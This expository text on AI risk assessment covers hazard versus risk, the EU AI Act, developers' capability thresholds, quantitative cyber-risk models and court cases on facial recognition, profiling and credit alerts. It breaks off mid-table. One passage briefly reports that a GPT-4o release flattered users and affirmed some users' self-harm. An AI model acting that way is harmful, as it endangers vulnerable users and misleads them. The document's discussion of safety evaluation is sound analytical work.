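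A severity-first assessor grades every event by severity, sets a threshold, and estimates probability only for the events above it. If the threshold is "could kill someone", the assessor drops the needless appointments and investigates the update properly. An assessor who started with probability, and discarded anything expected less than once a century, would have dropped the update before considering how many people it could kill.

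Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act takes a severity-first approach. For example, it bans the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with some exceptions, whatever the probability of harm. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III likewise have severe effects. Probability is considered afterwards, when Article 6(3) lets a provider show that its own system poses no significant risk. This is an interpretation, since Article 3(2) sets no order for assessing severity and probability and, as they point out, neither the Commission's impact assessment nor its later guidelines contain a method for calculating risk.

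One proposal is to combine a severity-first approach with a balancing analysis, which considers the expected risk, the benefits of the system's purpose, how far regulation would reduce the risk, and what regulation would cost everyone involved. This is closer to how legislators decide, but it needs even more estimates.

The severity-first method also has a weakness, because it ignores the real loss to patients and doctors from fifty thousand wasted appointments a year. A sensible compromise is to use severity to choose what to investigate and expected risk to compare the safeguards. Frequent minor harms can go on a separate list so that they aren't ranked against deaths.

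### Processed meat and tobacco

A well-known case of people mistaking a hazard for a risk comes from cancer research. In October 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, put processed meat in Group 1, its category for things that cause cancer in humans. Tobacco smoke and asbestos are also in Group 1, and some newspapers reported that bacon was as dangerous as cigarettes.

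The agency's groups reflect how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer, not how much cancer it causes. The evidence on processed meat was strong, but eating 50 grams a day raised the risk of bowel cancer by only about 18%, which would increase a 5% lifetime risk to 5.9%. Estimates at the time attributed about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide to diets high in processed meat, and about a million to tobacco.

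The classification and the agency's explanation of it were both correct, but readers mistook the category for a measure of danger. The same mistake is easy to make with several of the most widely used tools in AI governance.

### Lists of hazards under the name of risks

The MIT AI Risk Repository collects entries from published classifications of AI risk. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was built. By March 2025 the repository contained 1,612 "risks" from 65 documents. It records them as the original documents presented them, and its summary describes many as "hazards or harms". The subject headings include "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", which is a hazard, "lack of capability or robustness", which leads to model failures, and "increased inequality and decline in employment quality", which is a harm. None of these is a risk in the AI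 Act's sense, because entries don't have to include a probability.

The percentages show how often researchers listed each subject. AI system safety, failures and limitations account for 26% of the entries and misinformation for 4%, but this doesn't make safety failures six times as likely or as harmful. The total number of entries doesn't measure danger either. Rao and colleagues used a version with 967 entries, so the list had grown by two thirds, mainly because its compilers had read more documents.

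The repository is a good checklist for identifying hazards, which is one of its purposes. An assessor who copies its entries into a risk register still has to work out who is exposed, how likely the harm is and how severe it would be.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* tried to supply these judgements for 24 categories of risk. Its experts considered a scenario in which organisations and governments add no further AI-specific safeguards. For 18 of the categories, they put the probability of a catastrophic outcome between late 2025 and late 2030 at 10% or more on average. The study presents these figures as summaries of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies. The categories surely overlap, since one cyberattack could count in several, so the figures should not be combined as if the catastrophes were independent. Doing so would put the chance of at least one of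 the 18 at 85% or more.

### Capability scores and thresholds

Developers of the most advanced models test them for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software or helping to make a biological weapon. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats these tests as a way to assess hazards. It recommends also testing a model's propensity to use a capability, to judge how likely that capability is to cause harm. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe capabilities as sources of risk, and test scores as inputs to a risk model rather than its output.

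Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released later in 2025, solved between 55% and 60%. The score nearly tripled, but the risk of a cyberattack may have risen by much more or much less, depending on who can use the model, how well their targets defend themselves and whether the exercises resemble real networks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers nevertheless rely mainly on capability tests when they analyse a system's properties.

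A low score is also weak evidence. The Singapore document concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. It cites the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025. OpenAI's tests reportedly missed the model's excessive flattery and agreement with people, and the model affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

Many developers set capability thresholds, levels of AI ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. According to Anterola and colleagues, the evaluation organisation METR found such thresholds in nine of 12 published safety policies. How closely these thresholds relate to risk varies between companies.

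Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a stage called "inherent risk assessment", in which staff compare a model's capabilities with the thresholds. If the model reaches none of them, Google considers its risk acceptable. Google traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets each threshold at the minimum capability a model would need to cause that harm, so a model that truly lacks a necessary capability cannot cause harm by that path. This reasoning is sound, but the conclusion holds only if Google has found the important paths and its tests can show that a capability is absent, which the Singapore document questions.

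When a model reaches a threshold, Google considers more than its capability. For misuse, it looks at the safeguards, the scope of the release, past incidents and what other public models can do. If those models are equally capable and have few safeguards, Google considers the added risk of its own release likely to be low. The added risk may be low even when the total risk from all such models is high, so a reader needs to know which one a company has assessed.

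OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is organised around three categories of capability. Its "High" threshold for cyberattacks describes what a model can do, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Anterola and colleagues compare this with wording from Google's cyber threshold, which refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale". A model could therefore exceed OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google's.

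Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has thresholds, some of which depend on how people use a model as well as on its capabilities. But it requires a Risk Report every three to six months that must assess the absolute risk remaining after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Of these policies, it comes closest to requiring a risk assessment in the ordinary sense, although it doesn't require a numerical estimate. Its main thresholds do not cover cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic dropped that category in February 2026 but continued to test for it.

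Anterola and colleagues propose combining capability and exposure in one calculation. For each way of attacking, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm per success. They subtract the harm criminals would have caused without AI, then multiply by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's own service and lower for restricted access. It can exceed 1 if anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. Suppose a model would add $2 billion of harm a year through public access. With invented factors of 0.1 for vetted customers and 3 for a downloadable model, it would add $200 million or $6 billion, even though its capability score would be the same in both cases.

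### The AI Act's fixed list

Legal critics object that the AI Act fixes its high-risk categories in advance instead of assessing each system. A program that only removes duplicate job applications from a supermarket's files could fall within the recruitment category, though it could hardly hurt anyone, and its provider would have to document why it qualifies for an exemption. Yet the Act excludes military systems and leaves self-driving cars largely to other laws. The critics add that legislators chose the categories by political bargaining, with little data on how often each use causes harm.

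The Act's rule for the largest general-purpose models is even further from a risk estimate. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a "systemic risk". Computation is a rough indicator of capability, which is only a hazard. A smaller model used carelessly may pose a greater risk than a larger one that few people can use.

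The criticism is reasonable, but a legislator can have good reasons to use a fixed list. A provider can find out whether its tool is on a list without estimating any probabilities, and has less room to avoid the rules by producing a low risk estimate. Article 6(3) also makes the list less over-inclusive by exempting some listed tools that do not pose a significant risk.

Another complaint is that the Act does not weigh benefits against risks, but Gasiola and colleagues find such weighing in its exceptions. For example, the Act bans systems that infer employees' emotions but allows them for medical or safety reasons. Even if Gasiola and colleagues are right, the lack of evidence behind the original categories remains a problem, because nobody can check whether the listed uses harm more people than those left out.

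### When the hazard is reason enough to act

Treating a hazard as though it were a risk can still lead to the right decision. Suppose tests show that a model could guide a small group through making a pathogen that might kill millions. Nobody knows how many groups would try or how often they would succeed, and a developer that waited for a reliable probability would have to wait until attacks had happened. It makes sense to restrict the model because of the capability alone, particularly if the restriction barely inconveniences ordinary users.

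Other industries also set some limits without calculating probabilities. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine fixed guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilistic assessments of everything else. They recommend the same for AI, but note that firm guarantees are harder to give for trained models, whose developers cannot fully explain how they work, than for systems that engineers designed part by part.

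It is difficult to know when to stop reducing a risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* observes that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. Any probability above zero would then outweigh any benefit, and no developer could release anything. British safety law uses the principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Whoever is responsible must keep reducing the risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. In the pathogen example, the developer would have to block the dangerous requests but could keep the model available for school biology.

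Acting on the hazard is therefore most defensible when the harm would be extreme and irreversible, its probability is unknown, and the burden of the precaution is acceptable. None of these conditions holds for the chatbot's needless appointments. The developer should describe the decision accurately, as a precaution against a capability. If it announces a "high risk" instead, people will reasonably assume that someone has estimated a probability.

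### What risk models can supply

Since 2025, researchers have been trying to estimate some of the missing probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), from a workshop on the subject, describes the goal as producing outputs people can use in decisions, such as the probability that a system causes more than a given level of harm within a given time. A risk model sets out the steps from a capability to a harm and assigns a probability or quantity to each step.

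The largest published attempt to estimate risk from AI, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack. An attacker has to get through every step, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. With five steps and a 60% chance at each, an attack succeeds 8% of the time. If AI raised each chance to 70%, the attack would succeed 17% of the time. That would more than double the number of successful attacks, an increase that is hard to predict from a test score.

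The team first estimated each risk without AI. Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how the figures for one kind of attack, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular tests. They discussed their estimates, then estimated again. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion paper on the method, explains that expert judgement has to replace historical data because such data are scarce.

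The experts also gave the highest and lowest plausible values, because a best guess alone can be misleading. Suppose there are most likely 20 attackers, but there could be anywhere from 10 to 150. The formula that Murray and colleagues use for such quantities gives an average of (10 + 4 × 20 + 150) ÷ 6, or 40, twice the best guess. A computer then draws thousands of combinations of values to show the range of possible losses.

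For seven of the nine kinds of attack, the models estimated a higher risk with the AI of autumn 2025 than without AI. The largest relative increase was in phishing by amateurs. The estimates were much higher still for an AI that could reliably solve every task in the tests. In some models, the increase came mostly from more attackers, and in others from a higher chance of success or more damage per attack.

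These findings are useful for deciding where defenders might look first, but the numbers are uncertain. Human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine kinds of attack. For all nine, the team had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts. On the ransomware case, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' figures implied a much larger increase in total risk, by more than a factor of ten in some comparisons. The two cases in which AI seemed to lower the risk may also be partly artificial, because the model gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages.

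The human experts were not consistent either. One gave a value three times lower than the no-AI figure that was meant to be the starting point, and another gave the same answer for easy and hard tests. The tests don't cover persuasion and deception, which matter a lot in phishing. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The figures for "current" AI also describe models that developers have since surpassed.

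The cost of cybercrime is uncertain even before AI's effect is considered. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI increased that cost by a tenth, the extra harm could be from $10 billion to $100 billion a year, and uncertainty about the tenth would widen that range. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, so an estimate based on reported crime alone would probably be far too low.

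Anterola and colleagues applied the same structure to biological weapons and concluded that the evidence was too limited to support any numerical threshold, but they used the attempt to identify what evidence is missing. Until researchers can supply it, a developer deciding whether to release a model with relevant capabilities will have to rely mostly on what the model can do, how bad the result could be and what would be lost by restricting access.

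## Checking for interference with rights, with or without harm

A system can be unlawful even if its estimated risk is low. Police cameras can scan half a million faces without injuring anyone and still interfere with each person's right to private life. An assessor has to ask legal questions to find out whether a system interferes with rights, and the answers often don't depend on how well the model performs.

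### Establishing that a right is engaged

Lawyers call a right "engaged" when an act limits it enough to need a justification. To establish this, an assessor asks which right is at stake, who holds it, what act limits it and who owes the duty to respect it. The table lists the answers for three court cases.

| | Facial recognition in Wales | Political profiling in Austria | Credit reports in the United States |
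|---|---|---|---|
| Which right | Respect for private life | Protection of personal data | A right under credit law to reasonable care over accuracy |
| Who holds it | Everyone whose face the cameras scanned | Everyone whom the company profiled | Everyone with a credit file |
| What act limits it | Measuring a face and comparing it with a watchlist | Inferring a person's politics without consent | Flagging a person as a possible terrorist on the basis of a name |
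| Who owes the duty | The police | The company | The credit agency |

Assessors can easily undercount the people whose rights a system interferes with. South Wales Police argued that they processed the personal data only of people on their watchlist, because these were the only people they could name. The judges who first heard the case disagreed, since the facial recognition software distinguished each passer-by from everyone else. As the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v The Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) records, they also held that capturing someone's facial measurements "even momentarily" is enough to engage the right to private life, whether or not the face is in plain view.

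The American right comes from an ordinary statute. A court applying it asks whether the agency took reasonable care, whereas the police in Wales had to justify interfering with a human right.

### The test for justification

The European Convention on Human Rights, which British courts apply to the police, allows interference with private life that passes a test. The last column shows the test applied to a hypothetical hospital that wants facial recognition at its exits to stop patients with dementia from wandering off.

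| Step | What the assessor asks | The hospital's cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Is there a published rule, clear enough for people to foresee how it will affect them? | A policy states which patients may be on the list and which doors have cameras |
| Legitimate aim | Is the aim important enough to limit a right, and does the measure serve it? | The cameras help to keep confused patients safe |
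| Necessity | Could a less intrusive measure do the job without seriously compromising the aim? | Wristbands that set off an alarm might work as well |
| Proportionality | Is the balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests fair? | The cameras scan every visitor to find perhaps two patients a year |

A measure has to pass every step. If wristbands worked equally well, the hospital's cameras would fail the necessity step, no matter how good the aim was or how few visitors objected.

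An assessor may have to weigh one right against another. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects a company's freedom to conduct its business, so an assessor applying the AI Act can't assume that the affected person's right always prevails.

### An unlawful use that injured nobody

South Wales Police used live facial recognition on about 50 occasions between May 2017 and April 2019, and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. The software compared measurements of each face with a watchlist and deleted them immediately if it found no match. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the cameras on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and outside a defence exhibition in March 2018. He was not on a watchlist, and no officer spoke to him. The police could not check whether the cameras had captured his face, but accepted for the purposes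 of his legal case that they had.

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal held unanimously that the police had breached his right to private life because their use of the software lacked a sufficient legal basis. The police's policies left too much to individual officers, who could decide who went on a watchlist and where the cameras went. One watchlist category, "persons where intelligence is required", could cover anyone of interest to the police. The documents described the kinds of event at which the police had already tried the software, but set no limits on where it could be used.

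That was enough to decide the point, but the judges had heard full argument on proportionality and concluded that the police would have passed that step. They considered the potential benefits great and the effect on Bridges negligible. His lawyers wanted the court to count everyone the cameras had scanned, but the judges refused, saying it was "not a question of simple multiplication".

This reasoning conflicts with expected risk, under which a tiny harm to 500,000 people can outrank a grave harm to one. Its scope is also narrow, because Bridges had complained about two particular deployments, and the judges accepted that a court might have to consider everyone affected if somebody challenged a general policy. An assessor is usually examining a general policy, so it would be a mistake to rely on this reasoning to ignore how many people are affected.

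Bridges also won on discrimination, although his lawyers did not allege that the software was biased and nobody proved that it was. British public bodies must consider in advance whether a policy could have a discriminatory effect, and the police had never properly checked. They relied on an officer who reviewed 290 alerts, 208 of them false, and saw no sign of bias. The officer classed the people in 98.5% of the false alerts as white north European, almost the same share as in the correct alerts.

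The review could not support that conclusion, because nobody knew who had walked past the cameras without setting off an alert. White people set off 98.5% of the false alerts, and everyone else set off about three. If one passer-by in 20 belonged to another ethnic group, these people set off fewer false alerts per head than white people did. If only one in 200 did, they set off nearly three times as many per head. The figures for men and women also lacked a count of the people who had passed without an alert. Alerts for women were wrong 82% of the time, against 66% for men, partly because the software kept matching passers-by to two women with unusually generic features.

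The manufacturer would not release the details of its training data, for commercial reasons. The judges found this understandable, but the police still had their own duty to check. An officer reviewed every match before anyone acted on it, but this did not fulfil the duty either, because people also misidentify faces.

The police would still have lost on the main point if the software had been more accurate. It produced ten possible matches on the shopping street, two of them wrong. Its only match at the exhibition was correct, but that deployment was also unlawful.

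### A false match under a lawful policy

On 23 February 2024 the Metropolitan Police's cameras near London Bridge wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer community worker, to a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped and questioned him, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. This left him distressed, angry and afraid that it would happen again. In *Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026), decided in April, the High Court found no breach of his rights, although the software's mistake had harmed him.

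The legal basis had changed since Bridges. London's police may now use live facial recognition only at hotspots for crime or missing people, in protective security operations, or when specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be at a particular place. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) describes how the police find crime hotspots. They lay a grid of hexagons over London, score each one on three years of crime data, and select those in the top quarter for the local command area. They also draw on "operational experience", which the claimants considered too subjective. The judges took the phrase to mean the force's collective knowledge rather than one officer's hunch.

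The judges examined a policy that the police adopted in September 2024, more than six months after they stopped Thompson, and did not decide whether the stop itself was right. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, so, as Page notes, the judges never considered whether using the technology was necessary. The claimants also did not rely on the equality duty that had helped Bridges. The ruling therefore settles the legal basis and leaves the rest of the test open. Page reported in May that Thompson intended to appeal.

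The other claimant, Silkie Carlo, runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch and has stayed away from protests where the police were using the cameras. This effect is hard to find in test results, because the software never scans people who stay away.

In a clearer example of harm from a justified interference, a camera correctly identifies a man wanted on a warrant. Officers lawfully arrest him, and he loses his job because he spends the night in a cell. He has been harmed, but nobody has violated his rights.

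### A breach that is not yet damage

The British cases were about whether the police had acted lawfully. In Austria, the company had to stop what it was doing, and the remaining dispute was whether it also owed anyone money.

From 2017, Österreichische Post, the Austrian postal company, used an algorithm to estimate people's political leanings from social and demographic data, and sold the results to organisations for targeted advertising. The algorithm inferred that one man had a strong affinity with a particular party. He had not consented to the processing of his data, and the inference offended him. The company had not passed the inference to anyone else, but he described great upset, a loss of confidence and a feeling of exposure. He asked the courts to stop the processing and award him €1,000.

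The Austrian courts ordered the company to stop, but two of them refused him compensation. The appeal court explained that Austrian law compensated hurt feelings only if they reached a certain level of seriousness. Austria's supreme court then asked the EU's highest court how to interpret the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data.

In *UI v Österreichische Post AG* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a breach of the GDPR does not in itself entitle anyone to compensation. A claimant has to show a breach, damage, and a causal link between them. The court relied mainly on the wording of Article 82, which mentions "infringement" and "damage" separately. This would be unnecessary if every infringement were damage. The court also pointed out that people can complain to a regulator, and a regulator can impose a fine, without anyone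 having suffered damage.

But they rejected the Austrian threshold because the GDPR requires a broad understanding of damage, and a minimum level of seriousness would vary between courts. A claimant with a small loss can therefore succeed, provided they prove the loss is real. National law determines the amount of compensation, which should cover the whole damage but need not punish the company.

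None of this depended on whether the algorithm had predicted the man's politics correctly. Even if every prediction were correct, a company using such a model would still be processing political data without consent.

### The same false alert, sent and unsent

TransUnion, one of the three big American credit agencies, sold businesses an extra check on their customers. Its software compared only customers' first and last names with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals, so it flagged thousands of law-abiding people. In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California. The dealer ran a credit check, a salesman told him that he was on a "terrorist list", and his wife had to buy the car in her name.

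Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people. The jury awarded each of them $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, more than $60 million in total. An appeal court reduced the total to about $40 million. The US Supreme Court (2021) then divided the group according to what TransUnion had done with its members' reports during seven months of 2011.

| | Report went to a business | Report stayed with TransUnion |
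|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 1,853 (23%) | 6,332 (77%) |
| Misleading alert on file | Yes | Yes |
| Concrete harm, according to the majority | Yes, to their reputation | None |
| Can claim damages in federal court for the inaccuracy | Yes | No |

A person who sues in a federal court must have suffered a concrete harm because, in the majority's words, "an injury in law is not an injury in fact". The harm can be physical, financial or intangible, but it has to resemble one that American courts have traditionally recognised. Telling a business that someone may be a terrorist resembles defamation, but keeping an alert that says so in a database does not. The majority compared such an alert to an insulting letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer.

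The 6,332 also argued that they had suffered a risk of harm, because TransUnion could have sent out the alerts at any time. The majority compared them to a woman on her way home with a reckless driver swerving behind her. If she arrives safely, she has been at risk, but she cannot claim damages for a crash that did not happen. A court can order somebody to remove a risk that is substantial and imminent enough, but it cannot award damages until harm has occurred. The majority added that nobody had shown that the risk itself had distressed the 6,332, or even that they knew about the alerts.

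An assessor would have judged these files differently. The count of 1,853 covers seven months, but the claim covered 46. If 23% of the remaining files had gone to a business in each seven-month period, about 81% of the alerts would have gone out by the end of the 46 months. That estimate is probably too high, because the group consisted of people who had asked for their credit file during the seven months counted, and people tend to ask when they are about to borrow. Even so, the risk was clearly not trivial. The majority called the argument about the longer period "serious", but wanted evidence of reports that TransUnion had actually sent, which the lawyers had not produced.

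The software compared names as TransUnion intended, and the company argued that the phrase "potential match" was not literally false. But the jury found that TransUnion had not followed reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy, as the law requires.

### Failure, breach and harm vary independently

The cases show that an assessor cannot infer a breach of rights from a model failure, or harm from a breach. The cases in the last two rows are invented.

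| | Did the model fail? | Did anyone breach a right? | Did anyone suffer harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges at the exhibition | No | Yes | No |
| The man profiled in Austria | Not established | Yes | He was upset; the Austrian courts had to decide whether this was damage |
| TransUnion, 1,853 people | Yes, by the law's requirement | Yes | Yes |
| TransUnion, 6,332 people | Yes, by the law's requirement | Yes | No, according to the majority |
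| Thompson near London Bridge | Yes | The court found no breach | Yes, distress |
| A wanted man whom police lawfully arrest | No | No | Yes, he loses his job |
| A false alert that an officer rejects, under a lawful policy | Yes | No | No |

The remedies also differ. More accurate software would have spared Thompson the mistaken stop, but it would not have helped Bridges. A clearer policy would have met the main objection in Bridges's case, but Thompson could still be stopped by mistake, however clear the policy was.

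### Whether a breach is itself a harm

Four of the nine Supreme Court justices disagreed with the ruling on TransUnion, and Justice Clarence Thomas went furthest. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Limits Standing for Statutory Claims* explains that Thomas distinguished rights that belong to particular people from duties owed to the public. Someone who violates a particular person's right has wronged that person, who need not prove further harm. For example, a landowner can sue a trespasser who crossed a field and damaged nothing. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *Access to Justice* quotes Thomas's claim that this principle was "widespread at the founding" of the United States. The Center had filed a brief in the case and welcomed the dissent.

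According to an abstract in PogoWasRight's *Article on Article III Standing, Spokeo, and TransUnion*, eight justices had accepted the violation of a right as an injury in another case three months earlier, even though the claimant could show no harm and wanted only nominal damages.

The majority's main worry was that a legislature could otherwise let anybody sue over anything. If a factory in Maine pollutes a neighbour's land, the neighbour has a claim, but a resident of Hawaii should not have one merely because Congress has offered a reward for suing, since enforcing the law in general is the government's job. This is a good argument against the Hawaiian's claim, but it is weaker against the 6,332, because each of them had a false alert in their own file, while the Hawaiian has no connection to the polluted land. Boston University's *Standing and Privacy Harms* adds that Congress had expressly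 allowed such people to sue without showing any further injury.

Another objection is that some rights do not correspond to any traditional harm. Chemerinsky (2023), in *What's Standing After TransUnion*, cites the right to see government documents. Congress created it in 1966, and courts have always treated a refusal as enough of an injury to sue over. The *TransUnion* majority left some room for such rights by distinguishing the credit law before it from laws that entitle the whole public to information.

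The legal scholar Beske is more concerned with prevention. A 2003 US law forbids shops to print full card numbers on receipts, and customers could sue shops that did. This gave shops a reason to comply before any thief picked up a receipt. Since the TransUnion ruling, nearly every court has held that a customer with an unlawful receipt has suffered no injury. If customers can't sue until someone steals their identity, the law does much less to prevent the theft.

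Justice Elena Kagan took a position between Thomas and the majority. According to the ABA Journal's *Thomas, liberal justices dissent in SCOTUS standing decision*, she would still require a concrete injury but would count a risk of harm as one. Under her view, the 6,332 could have sued, but the Hawaiian presumably could not.

Much of this dispute is about who may claim money, which an assessor doesn't have to decide. Neither the American majority nor the EU judges held that a breach is acceptable until it hurts someone. But the word "harm" can still mislead, because a provider that follows the draft standard prEN 18228, which counts interference with a right as harm, may list as harmed thousands of people who could not claim compensation under the GDPR.

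*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* recommends assessing separately whether a system complies with its legal obligations and whether its use is detrimental to fundamental rights. An assessor who checks only for broken obligations will detect an effect on rights only if a specific rule happens to cover it.

Before a system goes into use, it is sensible to prevent breaches of rights whether or not they cause harm, and to record any injury or loss separately. An assessor at TransUnion who waited for harm would have left 6,332 misleading alerts in the database. But if the assessor had treated all 8,185 files alike, there would have been no reason to start with those that a car dealer or a landlord was about to request.

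## Weighing rights in a risk assessment

A legal check lists the rights that an AI system affects. A bank using AI to decide on loans might find that its tool reads applicants' account records, refuses some people by mistake and gives no reasons. The bank then has to decide which problem to address first and how much interference with applicants' rights it can accept in the end. Several official procedures cover this step, and researchers have published formulas for it, but lawyers disagree about whether it makes sense to score rights at all.

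### Three procedures

Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty applies to public bodies, to private companies that provide public services, and to companies that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. The bank would therefore have to assess its loan tool, but the supermarket chain could use its hiring tool without such an assessment, although both tools are high-risk. Gill-Pedro (2025) recounts in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* that the Commission's original proposal contained no such duty. The European Parliament wanted it for every deployer of a high-risk system, and the final negotiations limited it mostly to public bodies.

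The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a voluntary method called HUDERIA for assessing how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its committee on AI adopted the method in November 2024. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), businesses should carry out "human rights due diligence", a continuing effort to find out how they affect people's rights and to act on the findings.

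| | Article 27 assessment | HUDERIA | Due diligence under the Guiding Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Public bodies and some companies that use high-risk AI | Bodies that develop or use AI | Businesses |
| Is it compulsory? | Yes, from December 2027 | No | Not under the Principles themselves |
| What the assessor records | How, when and how often the system will run; whom it will affect; the specific risks of harm to them; who will oversee it; what happens if a risk materialises, including how people can complain | The system and its setting; the views of people it may affect; how grave, widespread, reversible and probable each impact is; a plan to reduce or remedy the impacts | The impacts on people; what the business did about them; whether that worked; what it told the public |
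| How to rank the entries | No method | Mainly by severity | By severity, then by likelihood |

A deployer sends the results of its Article 27 assessment to the authority that enforces the Act, using a template from the Commission's AI Office. The Office was still preparing the template in December 2025 with help from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, according to the agency's study *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

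Article 27 doesn't explicitly require the bank to assess whether the use is justified. The bank could describe its procedures, its applicants and its complaints desk without considering whether it needs to read account records at all. FRA recommends a final step in which the assessor asks whether the interference is necessary and whether it is proportionate to the benefits, given that there may be ways to reach the same goal without AI.

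The Guiding Principles give the clearest instructions on what to deal with first. A business that cannot address all its impacts at once should start with the most severe. Severity depends on scale (how grave the impact is), scope (how many people it affects) and irremediability (how hard it is to restore them to their previous position). An impact can be severe on one of these counts alone.

Suppose the bank refuses 3,000 people a year without giving reasons, and another 12 because the tool confuses them with relatives who have debts. The bank can send the 3,000 an explanation next month. But the 12 were buying homes, and by the time the bank corrects the mistake, the sellers have found other buyers. The bank has a good case for starting with the 12, even though the missing explanations affect 250 times as many people. The Principles contain no formula for deciding which problem to fix first,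 so the bank has to explain its choice.

### What providers and deployers do now

FRA's study shows that everyday practice is far from any of these procedures. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, the agency interviewed 38 people about AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. Eleven worked for providers, 10 for deployers and 5 for organisations that were both. The other 12 were experts, such as academics and staff of human rights bodies. The interviews focused on Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. FRA also heard from 18 members of the public.

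None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical performance and legal or business risks, and some tested for bias. One deployer of a system for asylum cases said it was an "unspoken premise" that the system did not compromise the right to asylum. A deployer in recruitment had measured bias by age and gender, which raised awareness but led to no new procedures. One provider had not written internal guidelines because its customers had shown too little interest in rights.

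The interviewees also mentioned few rights. Nobody from the education projects mentioned the right to education, and nobody from law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence, although one of the police systems estimated whether people who reported a theft were lying. According to one expert, the deployer of that system had done no assessment because it believed the system processed no personal data, but another expert thought the system did process such data.

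FRA says that its 38 interviews cannot represent the whole field, and the Act's duties did not yet apply at the time. The sample may make the field look better than it is, since the agency had trouble finding organisations willing to be interviewed. The results fit its 2020 research, except that more people now know about discrimination.

Most interviewees relied heavily on human oversight to protect rights. FRA warns against using it as the only safeguard, because people tend to trust a system's output too much and have biases of their own. Several interviewees asked for a template or questionnaire to guide them through the right questions. Researchers have since written many of these, some of which produce a numerical result.

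### A credit tool's score for human dignity

*Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, by Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, presents one such tool, FRIAct, and applies it to a fictional credit system called LoanLens. In LoanLens, a machine-learning program gives each loan applicant a credit score, and a chatbot helps a bank employee examine it. The employee makes the final decision and can override the score.

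FRIAct has two parts. One is a questionnaire about the system's design, in which each answer has a risk level from 1 to 10. The assessor averages the answers within each section and then averages the sections. LoanLens scores 7.5 for the way the bank deploys it, because it uses generative AI, but only 1.0 for human oversight. Its average over six sections is 3.1, or 31 on a scale of 100.

In the other part, a matrix, the assessor grades each right separately from 1 to 10. "Intensity" is how bad the worst outcome would be, "effort of remediation" is what it would take to put things right, and "likelihood" is the probability that an error by the system affects the right. For human dignity, Cosentini and colleagues give the maximum intensity of 10, because they regard a wrongful refusal of a loan as a severe violation of dignity. They give 2 for effort and 1 for likelihood, since an employee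 checks each decision. The calculation before launch is then:

Severity = (10 + 2) ÷ 2 = 6

Impact = severity × likelihood = 6 × 1 = 6

Final score = 0.3 × 31 + 0.7 × 6 = 13.5

A score below 50 is a pass. If the score is at least 50 but below 75, the bank has to reduce the risk before going further, and at 75 or more it must rethink the system. LoanLens passes on all nine rights in the matrix, with scores between 12.1 and 13.5.

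The likelihood grade matters most here, so the next table shows what happens when it changes while the questionnaire result stays at 31 and the intensity at 10.

| Effort of remediation | Likelihood | Score for dignity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 ("rare") | 13.5 | Pass |
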